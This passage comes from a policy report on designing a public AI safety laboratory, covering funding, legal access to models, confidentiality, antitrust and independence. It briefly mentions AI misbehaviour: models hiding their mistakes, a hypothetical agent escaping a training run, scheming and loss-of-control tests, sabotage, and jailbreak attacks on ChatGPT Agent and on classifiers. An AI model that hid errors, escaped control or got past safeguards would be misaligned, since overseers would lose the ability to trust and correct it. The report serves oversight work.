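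In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to what a developer needs, but the evidence is weaker. Petri had been an independent check on the small models, but here Sonnet 5 used Petri's scores to improve its data before Chen and colleagues used Petri to judge the result.

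All these tasks have a clear score. So did the task in an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026), argues that the most important judgements in alignment research have no such score. These include whether a test measures the danger that matters, and how much confidence a set of imperfect studies justifies. People are unreliable judges of this kind of work, so an agent trained on their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

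Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents with the same weights and training data will make correlated errors. If ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten come from copies of one agent that share a blind spot, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit this concern, since 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. But human researchers also follow fashions, and when an AI judge scored methods for novelty, the agents' winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored slightly higher than the human ideas.

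Agents can produce ideas very cheaply when the work has a clear score. An agent in the study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At Sarı's price for an H200, the training for 150 attempts would cost about $350. Training costs more when the models are larger or the fault takes longer to appear. If each attempt took 200 H100s for a week, 150 attempts would cost $16 million. A laboratory would then want experienced people to decide which few experiments to run.

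The laboratory would also need people to check the results. If a researcher spent two hours on each of the study's 1,601 methods, the checking would take about 3,200 hours and cost about $480,000 at the study's hourly rate. The accelerator time to train them all would cost less than $4,000. The laboratory could check only the highest-scoring methods, but it would then have to trust the automated scoring that picked them.

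Using agents would also make the laboratory dependent on the companies it examines, because those companies own the best agents. If it used Claude to look for faults in Claude, it could repeat Anthropic's mistakes, and it could lose access to Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has published the software that runs its automated researchers, so the laboratory could adapt it to use agents from several developers and compare their findings.

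### Dividing the budget

The table combines these costs into a rough budget. It assumes an average cost of $300,000 per employee for a laboratory that hires experienced AI researchers alongside less expensive engineers and support staff. It prices compute at the reserved H100 rate.

| | Small laboratory | Full size, staffed like the Software Engineering Institute | Full size, with fewer staff |
|---|---|---|---|
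| Annual budget | $30 million | $130 million | $130 million |
| Staff | 50, for $15 million | 700, for nearly the whole budget | 200, for $60 million |
| Security, premises and other costs | $5 million | Within the staff figure | $20 million |
| Compute | $10 million | Almost nothing | $50 million |
| H100s for the year | 350 | Almost none | 1,750 |

The small laboratory could keep ten copies of a trillion-weight model running and have 190 accelerators left, slightly too few to fine-tune another model of that size by ordinary methods. It could not also run ten large comparisons with high compute caps. It would have to specialise, perhaps in testing rival models or in interpretability, and borrow time on a public supercomputer for other work.

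With 1,750 accelerators, the larger laboratory could run the same ten copies, fine-tune four models of a trillion weights each at the same time, and train well over a hundred small research models a year. At least for research, 200 people with good equipment are therefore a better use of money than 700 without it. A laboratory that mainly writes standards and advises agencies would need more people and less compute.

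If automated researchers keep improving, an even larger share of the budget should go to compute, but nobody knows how much larger. The laboratory could begin with the smaller staff, use agents heavily on problems with clear scores, and hire more people when checking starts to fall behind. It should be slower to cut the staff who design the tests, because an agent working towards a bad test will produce bad results quickly and cheaply.

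## Setting the laboratory's legal powers and protections

Even a laboratory with 200 researchers and 1,750 accelerators cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or a law requires it. Legislation also affects what the laboratory can keep secret, how far rival companies may cooperate through it, and how easily a minister or a company can silence it.

### Compelling access

Voluntary agreements need no legislation, and they can cover things that are hard to define in a statute, such as long conversations with the engineers who trained a model. But a developer can refuse an awkward request without breaking the law.

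The European Union can already compel companies to give access to their AI models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) if a company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate risks large enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons and a deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start using these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

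The Article does not mention weights, so a developer might argue that access through an interface is enough. Its purpose is to enforce the Act and investigate risks, so it would not support years of open-ended interpretability research. But the Commission may appoint outside experts who are independent of AI companies to do the evaluation, and a public laboratory's staff could qualify. The developer would know, however, that the staff's findings might lead to a fine.

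In the United States, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed the most sweeping power. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold meant to capture only frontier models. Developers would have to provide code, training data, weights and architecture details on request. The department would run standardised tests, some classified, for dangers such as loss of control and scheming.

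According to CongressDocket's summary of the bill, nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. That minimum is less than 2 percent of daily revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the ban on deployment would do more to make companies cooperate.

This bill would give a laboratory most of what it needs for white-box research. But the Energy Department should examine weights at the developers' sites where possible, so that thieves don't have a single target. The bill's threshold may also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, and the department could change the definition only with a joint resolution of Congress.

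The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House, would instead give access to private organisations. It would cover developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and, on request, give it access to any unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, but the verifier would report any serious limit on its access. Refusal could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance.

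A public laboratory could apply for a licence, but it would then depend on developers to choose and pay it. It would do better as a subcontractor. The bill would let a verifier pass part of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, which would take on the same duties of confidentiality and independence. The laboratory could therefore do the interpretability work for several verifiers. It would still see only what each assessment required, so Congress would have to amend the bill to give the laboratory access for general research.

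Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the government do its own testing. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. The secretary could presumably use a laboratory's staff as auditors, but this depends on wording that Reuters had not seen.

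OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes compulsory testing of the most capable models before release. CAISSI would evaluate each model and could recommend changes, but could not block its release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISSI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would stop a slow agency from delaying a harmless product, but it would also give a government a reason to underfund the agency. If CAISSI could finish two evaluations in the time allowed and received five models at once, three could be released untested.

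OpenAI's position seems to have hardened since. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked in September for compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. How much this requirement adds depends on who decides whether a model has passed.

### Where the American bills stand

| Law or bill | Who gets access | How | Status in early December 2026 |
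|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission and experts it appoints | Legal duty | In force |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Legal duty, with weights on request | Not law; no recorded progress between its introduction in September 2025 and June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed private verifiers | Legal duty for the largest developers | Not law; Trahan is revising it |
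| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar proposal | Government auditors | Order from the commerce secretary | Under negotiation in September; no consensus since |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | A renamed CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Not law; revised text dates from June 2026 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a vote in December.

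Those hopes now look optimistic. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audits of companies that use AI to build new models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a law or whether it should override state rules.

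This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, where Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

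An American laboratory that opens in 2027 should therefore plan to work under voluntary agreements. It could word these agreements so that a later law would strengthen them, for example by using the FRONTIER Act's list of materials that a verifier can request.

### Keeping companies' secrets

Developers will share more with a laboratory that can keep secrets. In the United States, a federal laboratory usually works with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Both can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the company can contribute money. The law forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that the company brings to the project. The agency can also withhold sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years.

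The law lets the laboratory keep results confidential for up to five years, which is longer than the commercial life of most models. If the laboratory routinely used the whole period, it would mostly publish results about models no longer on the market, and other developers would repeat mistakes it already knew about. The laboratory could instead promise each company six months of confidentiality by default and require a written reason for anything longer.

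Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. This law generally doesn't cover FFRDC staff, so their sponsor would have to put equivalent duties in the contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets a company sue anyone who misuses its secrets. That Act protects people who report suspected crimes to the government in confidence, and a laboratory should tell its staff about this protection.

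Companies probably worry too much about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, because it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that a company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

Some of the new bills would add a wider exemption. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would exempt verifiers' reports and supporting materials from FOIA. Its current wording may not work, because a law passed since 2009 can create such an exemption only if it cites a particular paragraph of FOIA, and the bill cites only the section. The sponsors could easily fix this. If the bill passed unchanged, a journalist who was denied a report would have grounds to challenge the denial in court, although the ordinary exemption would still protect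 trade secrets.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) cites the right paragraph but would withhold much more from the public. It would establish CAISSI in statute under another name and let it sign voluntary testing agreements. The centre could publish its evaluations, but it could not release any information a company had provided without the company's consent. A developer might claim that such information includes the answers its model gave during a test.

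If that reading prevailed, the laboratory could rarely compare rival models in public. If each of five developers independently agreed to publication 80 percent of the time, the laboratory could publish all five results only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Companies with poor results would also refuse more often. If the models failed a safety test 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of the time and the developers of the two worst models refused, the published average failure rate would fall from 6 percent to 4.

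A statute can prevent this by stating that a laboratory's own measurements belong to the laboratory. Companies would keep control of what they supplied, such as weights and training records, but not of test scores. The FRONTIER Act has a sensible procedure for harder cases. A developer would publish each verifier's report within 30 days, could redact it only for listed reasons, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the attorney general or a participating state thought a redaction was too broad, the Commerce Department would review it within another 30 days.

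The government should promise only as much secrecy as it intends to give. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. A law that states from the start which findings the laboratory will publish would avoid most such claims.

British law gives less room for a special arrangement, but Britain may not need one. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it, with exemptions for information that companies provide in confidence. The Act does not cover the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose freedoms TBI wanted for Sentinel. The same exclusion would save a laboratory some paperwork but prevent outsiders from checking how it dealt with the companies.

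### Whether rivals may cooperate through it

American antitrust law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide customers as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A company that breaks the law may have to pay its victims three times their losses.

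Most of a public laboratory's work carries little antitrust risk. Developers that help build a common test do not raise prices or reduce the number of models on sale. The risk is greater when cooperation affects what companies release and when. If five developers agreed to delay their next models until a safety method was ready, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on output, even if its purpose was good. Felstead lists a pause after a model crosses a danger threshold as a useful form of cooperation, but also discusses output restrictions as one of the main antitrust concerns.

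The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits before ruling that it violates antitrust law. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the notified conduct can normally recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The Act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, but not agreements to restrict the sale of products developed outside the venture or exchanges of price, cost or sales information that the research doesn't need.

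A laboratory could therefore notify the agencies of its joint projects and gain useful protection without any new law. It could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not stop private lawsuits, but it would reassure company lawyers, who have had less official guidance since 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

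In Europe, a regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements from competition law's ban on restrictive agreements, but rivals qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 percent. The leading AI developers would probably exceed this share. They could still argue that a particular project's benefits justify it, but they would need lawyers to make that case for each project.

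The companies disagree about whether they need an American exemption. Amodei has asked for a narrow one, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit. In June OpenAI had asked policymakers for "legal certainty" about sharing threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. OpenAI's two positions are compatible because official guidance could provide certainty without an exemption.

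Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption that would cover only information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. NDTV Profit, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill at the end of November, so relying on the exemption would be premature.

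Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for exemptions. He is concerned about barriers to new competitors. This concern applies more strongly to an exemption that lets companies set standards, as they plan to do through their own body, than to one that lets them report dangerous failures. A laboratory can address this concern by giving its tools to every developer on the same terms, including small companies that contribute nothing.

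A public intermediary lowers the antitrust risk but does not remove it. Developers can send their records to the laboratory without seeing each other's, and the laboratory can decide what to publish without asking them. But companies can form an illegal agreement through a go-between, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. If the laboratory told each developer that the others would wait for its results before releasing a model, and they all then waited, a court might see an agreement. The laboratory's public status would not necessarily protect them, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from government officials does not make an illegal agreement legal. A government that wants a pause should therefore order one by law.

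The laboratory also has to be careful that the totals it publishes don't reveal an individual developer's data. American agencies once had a rule of thumb for surveys of hospital prices and wages: an outside party should collect the data, and each statistic should draw on at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25 percent of it. The agencies withdrew the rule in 2023, but it is still a useful test of whether totals conceal their sources. A record of 50,000 test runs would fail if one developer supplied 46,000 of them, or 92 percent. Safety records rarely reveal prices, but they can reveal what an unreleased model can do. Because there are so few frontier developers, the laboratory should leave out model names, release plans and training methods, and publish some findings as descriptions instead of numbers.

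### Whether it should also enforce

Aviation has separated safety research from punishment for longer than any other field. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning to other airlines.

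The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme in 1975 for people to report near-misses. Many pilots did not trust it, because the same agency could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then return the strip, remove details that could identify the person, and add the report to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes, which the programme does not cover. The FAA also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the past five years. It can still investigate the event using other evidence.

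NASA has received more than two million reports, including around 100,000 a year recently. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes to a body that cannot punish them, but weaker evidence of how many accidents the reports prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can calculate from the database how often a problem occurs. Some pilots no doubt report mainly to avoid a penalty.

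The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, a separate scheme that began in 2007, pools data from the airlines themselves. MITRE, the nonprofit that also runs the cybersecurity FFRDC, holds the data. Airlines contribute records from aircraft and reports from crews. MITRE's analysts remove identifying details and look for hazards across the industry, and each airline can compare its own rate of a problem with the average. A board of government and industry representatives oversees the programme, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data for enforcement. By the FAA's count, participating airlines operate about 99 percent of American airline flights.

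A joint government and industry safety team uses the pooled data. The FAA says the team's work, along with new aircraft and rules, helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. But the pooling began only at the end of that period, so it cannot explain most of the fall. Aviation's record is evidence for a whole system of reporting, research and regulation, but only weak evidence about pooling alone.

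Aviation also shows that a regulator, like a company, can ignore a finding. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found existing records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came close to each other there. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data and the power to move the helicopter route, but did not move it until after the crash.

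The case for giving a laboratory enforcement powers is that companies may otherwise ignore it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes this argument in detail. Under the plan, government examiners would test each developer's models and inspect its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. Their findings would help determine the next set of binding standards. The government could penalise companies that fell short, and in an emergency it could stop a model for 72 hours, or longer if it went to court.

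ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its own safety plan and judging whether the plan is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help with the checking, but the government would always judge the plan itself. This is a good reason for a regulator to have its own experts, but it doesn't show that companies should bring their unsolved problems to those same experts.

The disagreement depends on what share of serious problems developers disclose to the laboratory, and what share of those somebody then fixes. Multiplying the two gives the share of all serious problems that get fixed this way. If a laboratory without powers learns of 80 percent of problems and gets 40 percent of those fixed, the result is 32 percent. If a laboratory that can punish learns of only 40 percent but gets 90 percent of those fixed, the result is 36 percent. If a separate regulator pushes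 companies to act on the laboratory's findings, and both shares are 70 percent, the result is 49 percent. Nobody has measured these shares for AI, and small changes would reverse the order, but the best arrangement may be a laboratory and a separate regulator with a strong connection between them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a useful model for connecting the laboratory to a regulator. It can compel people to provide evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. When it sends a safety recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. Similarly, a public laboratory could have the right to examine models but not to punish developers, and a regulator could be required to publicly accept or reject each of its recommendations.

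The law would also have to specify which information from the laboratory a regulator may use. The AI Security and Innovation Act protects companies too much, because it would bar any government from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave CAISSI. A developer could disclose a dangerous flaw to CAISSI and then argue that regulators may not act on it. The FAA's rule is better because it protects the report but lets the regulator investigate the same event using other evidence. The laboratory should also have to tell the regulator about any immediate danger to life. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to do this within 72 hours, and the commerce secretary could then suspend a model for up to 45 days, or longer after a formal finding.

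Copying NASA's scheme would be harder in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing names may not hide who made a report. If a report describes an agent that escaped from a large training run in September, people in the industry will probably guess the company. The laboratory would have to delay such reports or combine them with others. Pilots also have a strong reason to report, because the FAA could otherwise penalise them. American AI developers face few federal penalties for a near-miss, so a promise of leniency would give them little incentive. A confidential reporting scheme would probably work better after Congress passed a law with real penalties.

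### Protecting the laboratory's independence

A laboratory that cannot punish anyone depends on its reputation, so its founding law should make it hard for a government or a company to influence its findings. The director should have a fixed term longer than the interval between elections, and the law should list the grounds for dismissal. The AI Security and Innovation Act has no such protection, although CAISSI's recent turnover of directors shows the need for it.

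Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts of the public finances, has stronger legal protections. The finance minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its leaders. The law also gives the Office "complete discretion" over how it does its job. Parliament could apply the same rules to UK AISI, which is still a directorate of a ministry.

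Fixed terms may be less reliable in the United States. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman before his term had ended. An FFRDC has some advantage because its director works for the outside operator. The government could still threaten not to renew the contract, so the law should require the government to publish its reasons if it ends the contract early.

The laboratory's funding also needs protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, twice what CAISSI gets now, but Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. An earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation offered CAISSI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress could appropriate a sum like this at the start and let the laboratory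 spend it over several years. This would make it harder for an annoyed government to stop a study halfway through, and the laboratory could sign longer contracts for computing power, which are usually cheaper.

The law should require the laboratory to publish its reports, because a director who is only permitted to publish may give in to pressure. It could set a deadline of 90 days after each evaluation, with a short list of acceptable reasons for delay. Ministers and companies could see a report a few days early to point out errors, but the laboratory would make the final decision and record every change they requested. If part of a report had to stay secret, the laboratory would publish the rest and send the full version to a legislative committee with the necessary clearance.

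Finally, the law should limit the money the laboratory takes from companies. Standard CRADA rules allow a company to contribute funds to a joint project. For the small laboratory with a $30 million budget, a gift of $10 million in computing credits would equal its entire compute budget, and the donor could cripple it by withdrawing the credits. Developers could instead pay a compulsory levy to the treasury, in proportion to their spending on training, and the legislature would fund the laboratory separately. American drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing their products, but Congress renews those fees every five years after the regulator has negotiated with the industry. An AI levy should have a permanent formula, so that companies don't get a regular chance to bargain with the laboratory that tests their models.

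## Getting results adopted and keeping independent checks

A laboratory with secure funding and the right to publish will still achieve little if developers ignore its results. But if developers rely on it too much, its mistakes will affect all of them at once. Its designers therefore need to plan how developers will use and keep checking its work.

### From a finding to a fix

After CAISI demonstrated its attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed the two flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The flaws had looked harmless until then, so a private report to a developer should include a working attack, the model version, and enough detail for the developer's engineers to reproduce the attack.

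Those flaws were probably easier to repair than most, because they were in the software around the model. A model that has learned to hide its mistakes may need weeks of further training, which can cause new faults.

The laboratory should then test the fix. If an attack that used to work half the time now fails ten times in a row, the fix has almost certainly helped, because the chance of this happening without any change is only about one in a thousand. But ten failures are still compatible with an attack that works 26 percent of the time. It takes about 100 failures in a row to bring that figure down to 3 percent. The testers also have to vary the attack, since a real attacker would.

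The British and American institutes have both worked in repeated rounds like this. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each institute tested several versions of the company's classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week from May to August 2025. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards. A laboratory that tests prototypes can influence a design while it is still easy to change.

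After the retest, the laboratory should publish its own account of what it found. In 2025 the companies mostly published the findings themselves and could choose which ones to describe. NIST referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the security improvements that had resulted from the institutes' work. The laboratory could follow Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software and normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If no developer knows how to fix a flaw, the laboratory could announce the flaw but withhold the working attack.

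Other developers should hear about a flaw well before the public does, because their models may share it. The laboratory could check those models itself, then privately send each affected company the attack and the fix.

### Where results get stuck

A fix for one model may not work on another. For example, researchers might train a program to recognise lies from a model's activations. The same pattern of activations will usually mean something different in a rival's model, so each developer would have to train its own version. The laboratory should therefore give developers the training examples, the instructions and a test of whether the new version works.

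Cost is another obstacle, because a company that goes without a safeguard could charge less than a rival that adopts it. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work, reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The classifiers also needed 23.7 percent more computing power and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percent. For a company that spends $2 billion a year running its models for customers, the extra computing power would cost $474 million, more than three times the budget of a full-size laboratory.

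Anthropic has since developed a version that it describes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* as more efficient. A public laboratory could also make existing safeguards more efficient. Making one ten times cheaper might protect more people than inventing a stronger one that only the richest developer will use.

Results can also arrive too late. If a laboratory has a model for 20 business days and spends 18 of them testing and writing, the developer has two days to fix whatever it found. The laboratory should report each serious flaw as soon as somebody can reproduce it, and send the full analysis later. It also needs to know whom to contact at the developer. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident in its cyber evaluation, nine days after the test began. It is unclear when the institute's staff first noticed the incident, but OpenAI afterwards called for clearer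 procedures for notifying companies and escalating incidents.

A developer may read a report and do nothing. Unless a law requires a reply, the laboratory's best response is to publish how many serious findings each developer has left unanswered for more than 90 days.

### Inspect as a shared tool

Developers can adopt a tool more easily than a recommendation, because a tool can save them work immediately. UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source testing software, in May 2024.

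A test in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset contains the questions or tasks. A solver controls how the model attempts them, for instance by giving it instructions and letting it use a web browser or write programs. A scorer grades the result by comparing it with a correct answer, running the model's code, or using another model to judge it. Inspect can run the model's code in an isolated environment, and it records every step so that researchers can see why a model failed. Researchers can repeat the test on a rival's model by changing one setting.

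Inspect has users outside the British government. METR moved its measurements of AI agents from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect. Anthropic built its auditing tool Petri on Inspect. Outside contributors have helped write a public collection of more than 100 ready-made tests.

This is good evidence that the software is useful, since nobody has to use it and METR already had an alternative. It is much weaker evidence that models have become safer, because a company can use Inspect to run a bad test, or run a good one and release the model despite the result. Download counts are even weaker evidence because they include students and people who tried the software once. A better measure would be how often a test run in Inspect led a developer to delay or change a model, but developers don't publish this.

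Widespread use of Inspect also means that one fault, such as counting polite refusals as harmful answers or stopping agents too early, could affect results at several organisations. Because its code is open, any user can find the fault and propose a correction, but users may not look if they assume that somebody else already has. When METR stopped relying on Vivaria, it saved the effort of maintaining a second system but lost a way to check whether a surprising result came from the model or the software.

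### What happened at SEMATECH

Rival companies have pooled research with public support before. In 1987, 14 American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. They were losing customers to Japanese companies. According to the National Academies, people supported the consortium because they believed no single company could develop the manufacturing technology it needed.

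*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how Sematech, a semiconductor research consortium, was funded. The Defense Department paid just under half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member contributed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales paid 2 percent of them, while one with $5 billion paid 0.3 percent. Smaller companies complained that they could not afford to join. A laboratory that charged developers a levy could avoid this problem by having no minimum or maximum.

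Member companies also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. Several executives said that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through personal contact, which is a good argument for secondments at a safety laboratory.

SEMATECH soon changed its purpose. In 1989 its immediate aim was to show it could make two types of memory chip at factory scale, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). By 1991 it was spending about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with makers of manufacturing equipment, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Three members had left by January 1993, complaining that it had strayed from developing better manufacturing processes.

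The new work may still have been more useful to the industry as a whole, because better equipment could help every chip maker. At first, equipment makers that developed products with SEMATECH's help could not sell them to non-members for a year. SEMATECH dropped this rule in late 1991 after strong criticism, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months before others. A safety laboratory may also discover that its original plan was wrong. It should be able to change the plan, but it should explain the change publicly. It should also offer its tools to every developer on the same day.

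Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control* reports that the federal government had contributed $690 million to Sematech, and the companies had matched it, by the time membership had fallen to 11. Federal funding ended in 1996. The members then contributed more than they had before, which suggests that most of them thought the research was worth the money. Developers' willingness to pay for a safety laboratory would be weaker evidence of its value, because they might also pay for a laboratory that judged them leniently.

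### The effect on members' own research

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH added to its members' research or replaced some of it. They considered two reasons companies would join. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to fund research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals, so total spending rises. The "sharing" hypothesis is that members stop duplicating each other's research, which lowers total spending.

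The economists collected data on 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's members. They compared changes in the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, adjusting for each company's age and usual spending and for changes across the industry. In most of their estimates, membership reduced this share by 1 to 1.8 percentage points. They applied a reduction of 1.4 points to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and concluded that SEMATECH had cut members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or about 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

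The $300 million already takes account of what the members paid SEMATECH. If the six companies each contributed the maximum of $15 million, their in-house research spending fell by about $390 million.

The estimate is not very reliable. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. They found that the original paper had swapped its results for two different measures of research spending, and that 12 of its 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. They added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still very uncertain. They cautiously concluded that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

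They also objected to the idea that a shared project must either replace company research or commit companies to more of it. Suppose two companies must each do $60 million of preliminary research before starting a $50 million project that would earn $100 million. Alone, each would spend $110 million and lose money, so neither begins. If they share the preliminary research, each pays $30 million for it and $50 million for its own project, and makes a $20 million profit. Total research spending rises from nothing to $160 million, even though the companies have only avoided duplicating the preliminary research.

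A public safety laboratory could add to developers' own spending on safety or replace it. A developer that gets free testing software might spend the savings on harder tests or on a new data centre. Research subsidies in other industries have done both, so the laboratory's designers should not assume that public money will produce an equal increase in safety work.

Irwin and Klenow considered lower spending efficient if SEMATECH's members still got the same knowledge. This makes sense for chip manufacturing, where a company soon finds out if a shared process doesn't work, because its factory produces faulty chips. A developer that relies on a faulty safety test, however, may see nothing wrong until the model causes harm. Paying a second team to search for the same flaw may be the only way to discover that the first team missed something, even if it looks like duplicate spending in the accounts.

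Sharing suits some safety work better than other work. Five developers gain little by each writing software to record what an agent does or building a secure network for cyber tests. They gain more when five teams look for signs of sabotage and decide separately whether a model is safe to release. Each company also needs its own experts to understand the laboratory's findings and adapt them to its models.

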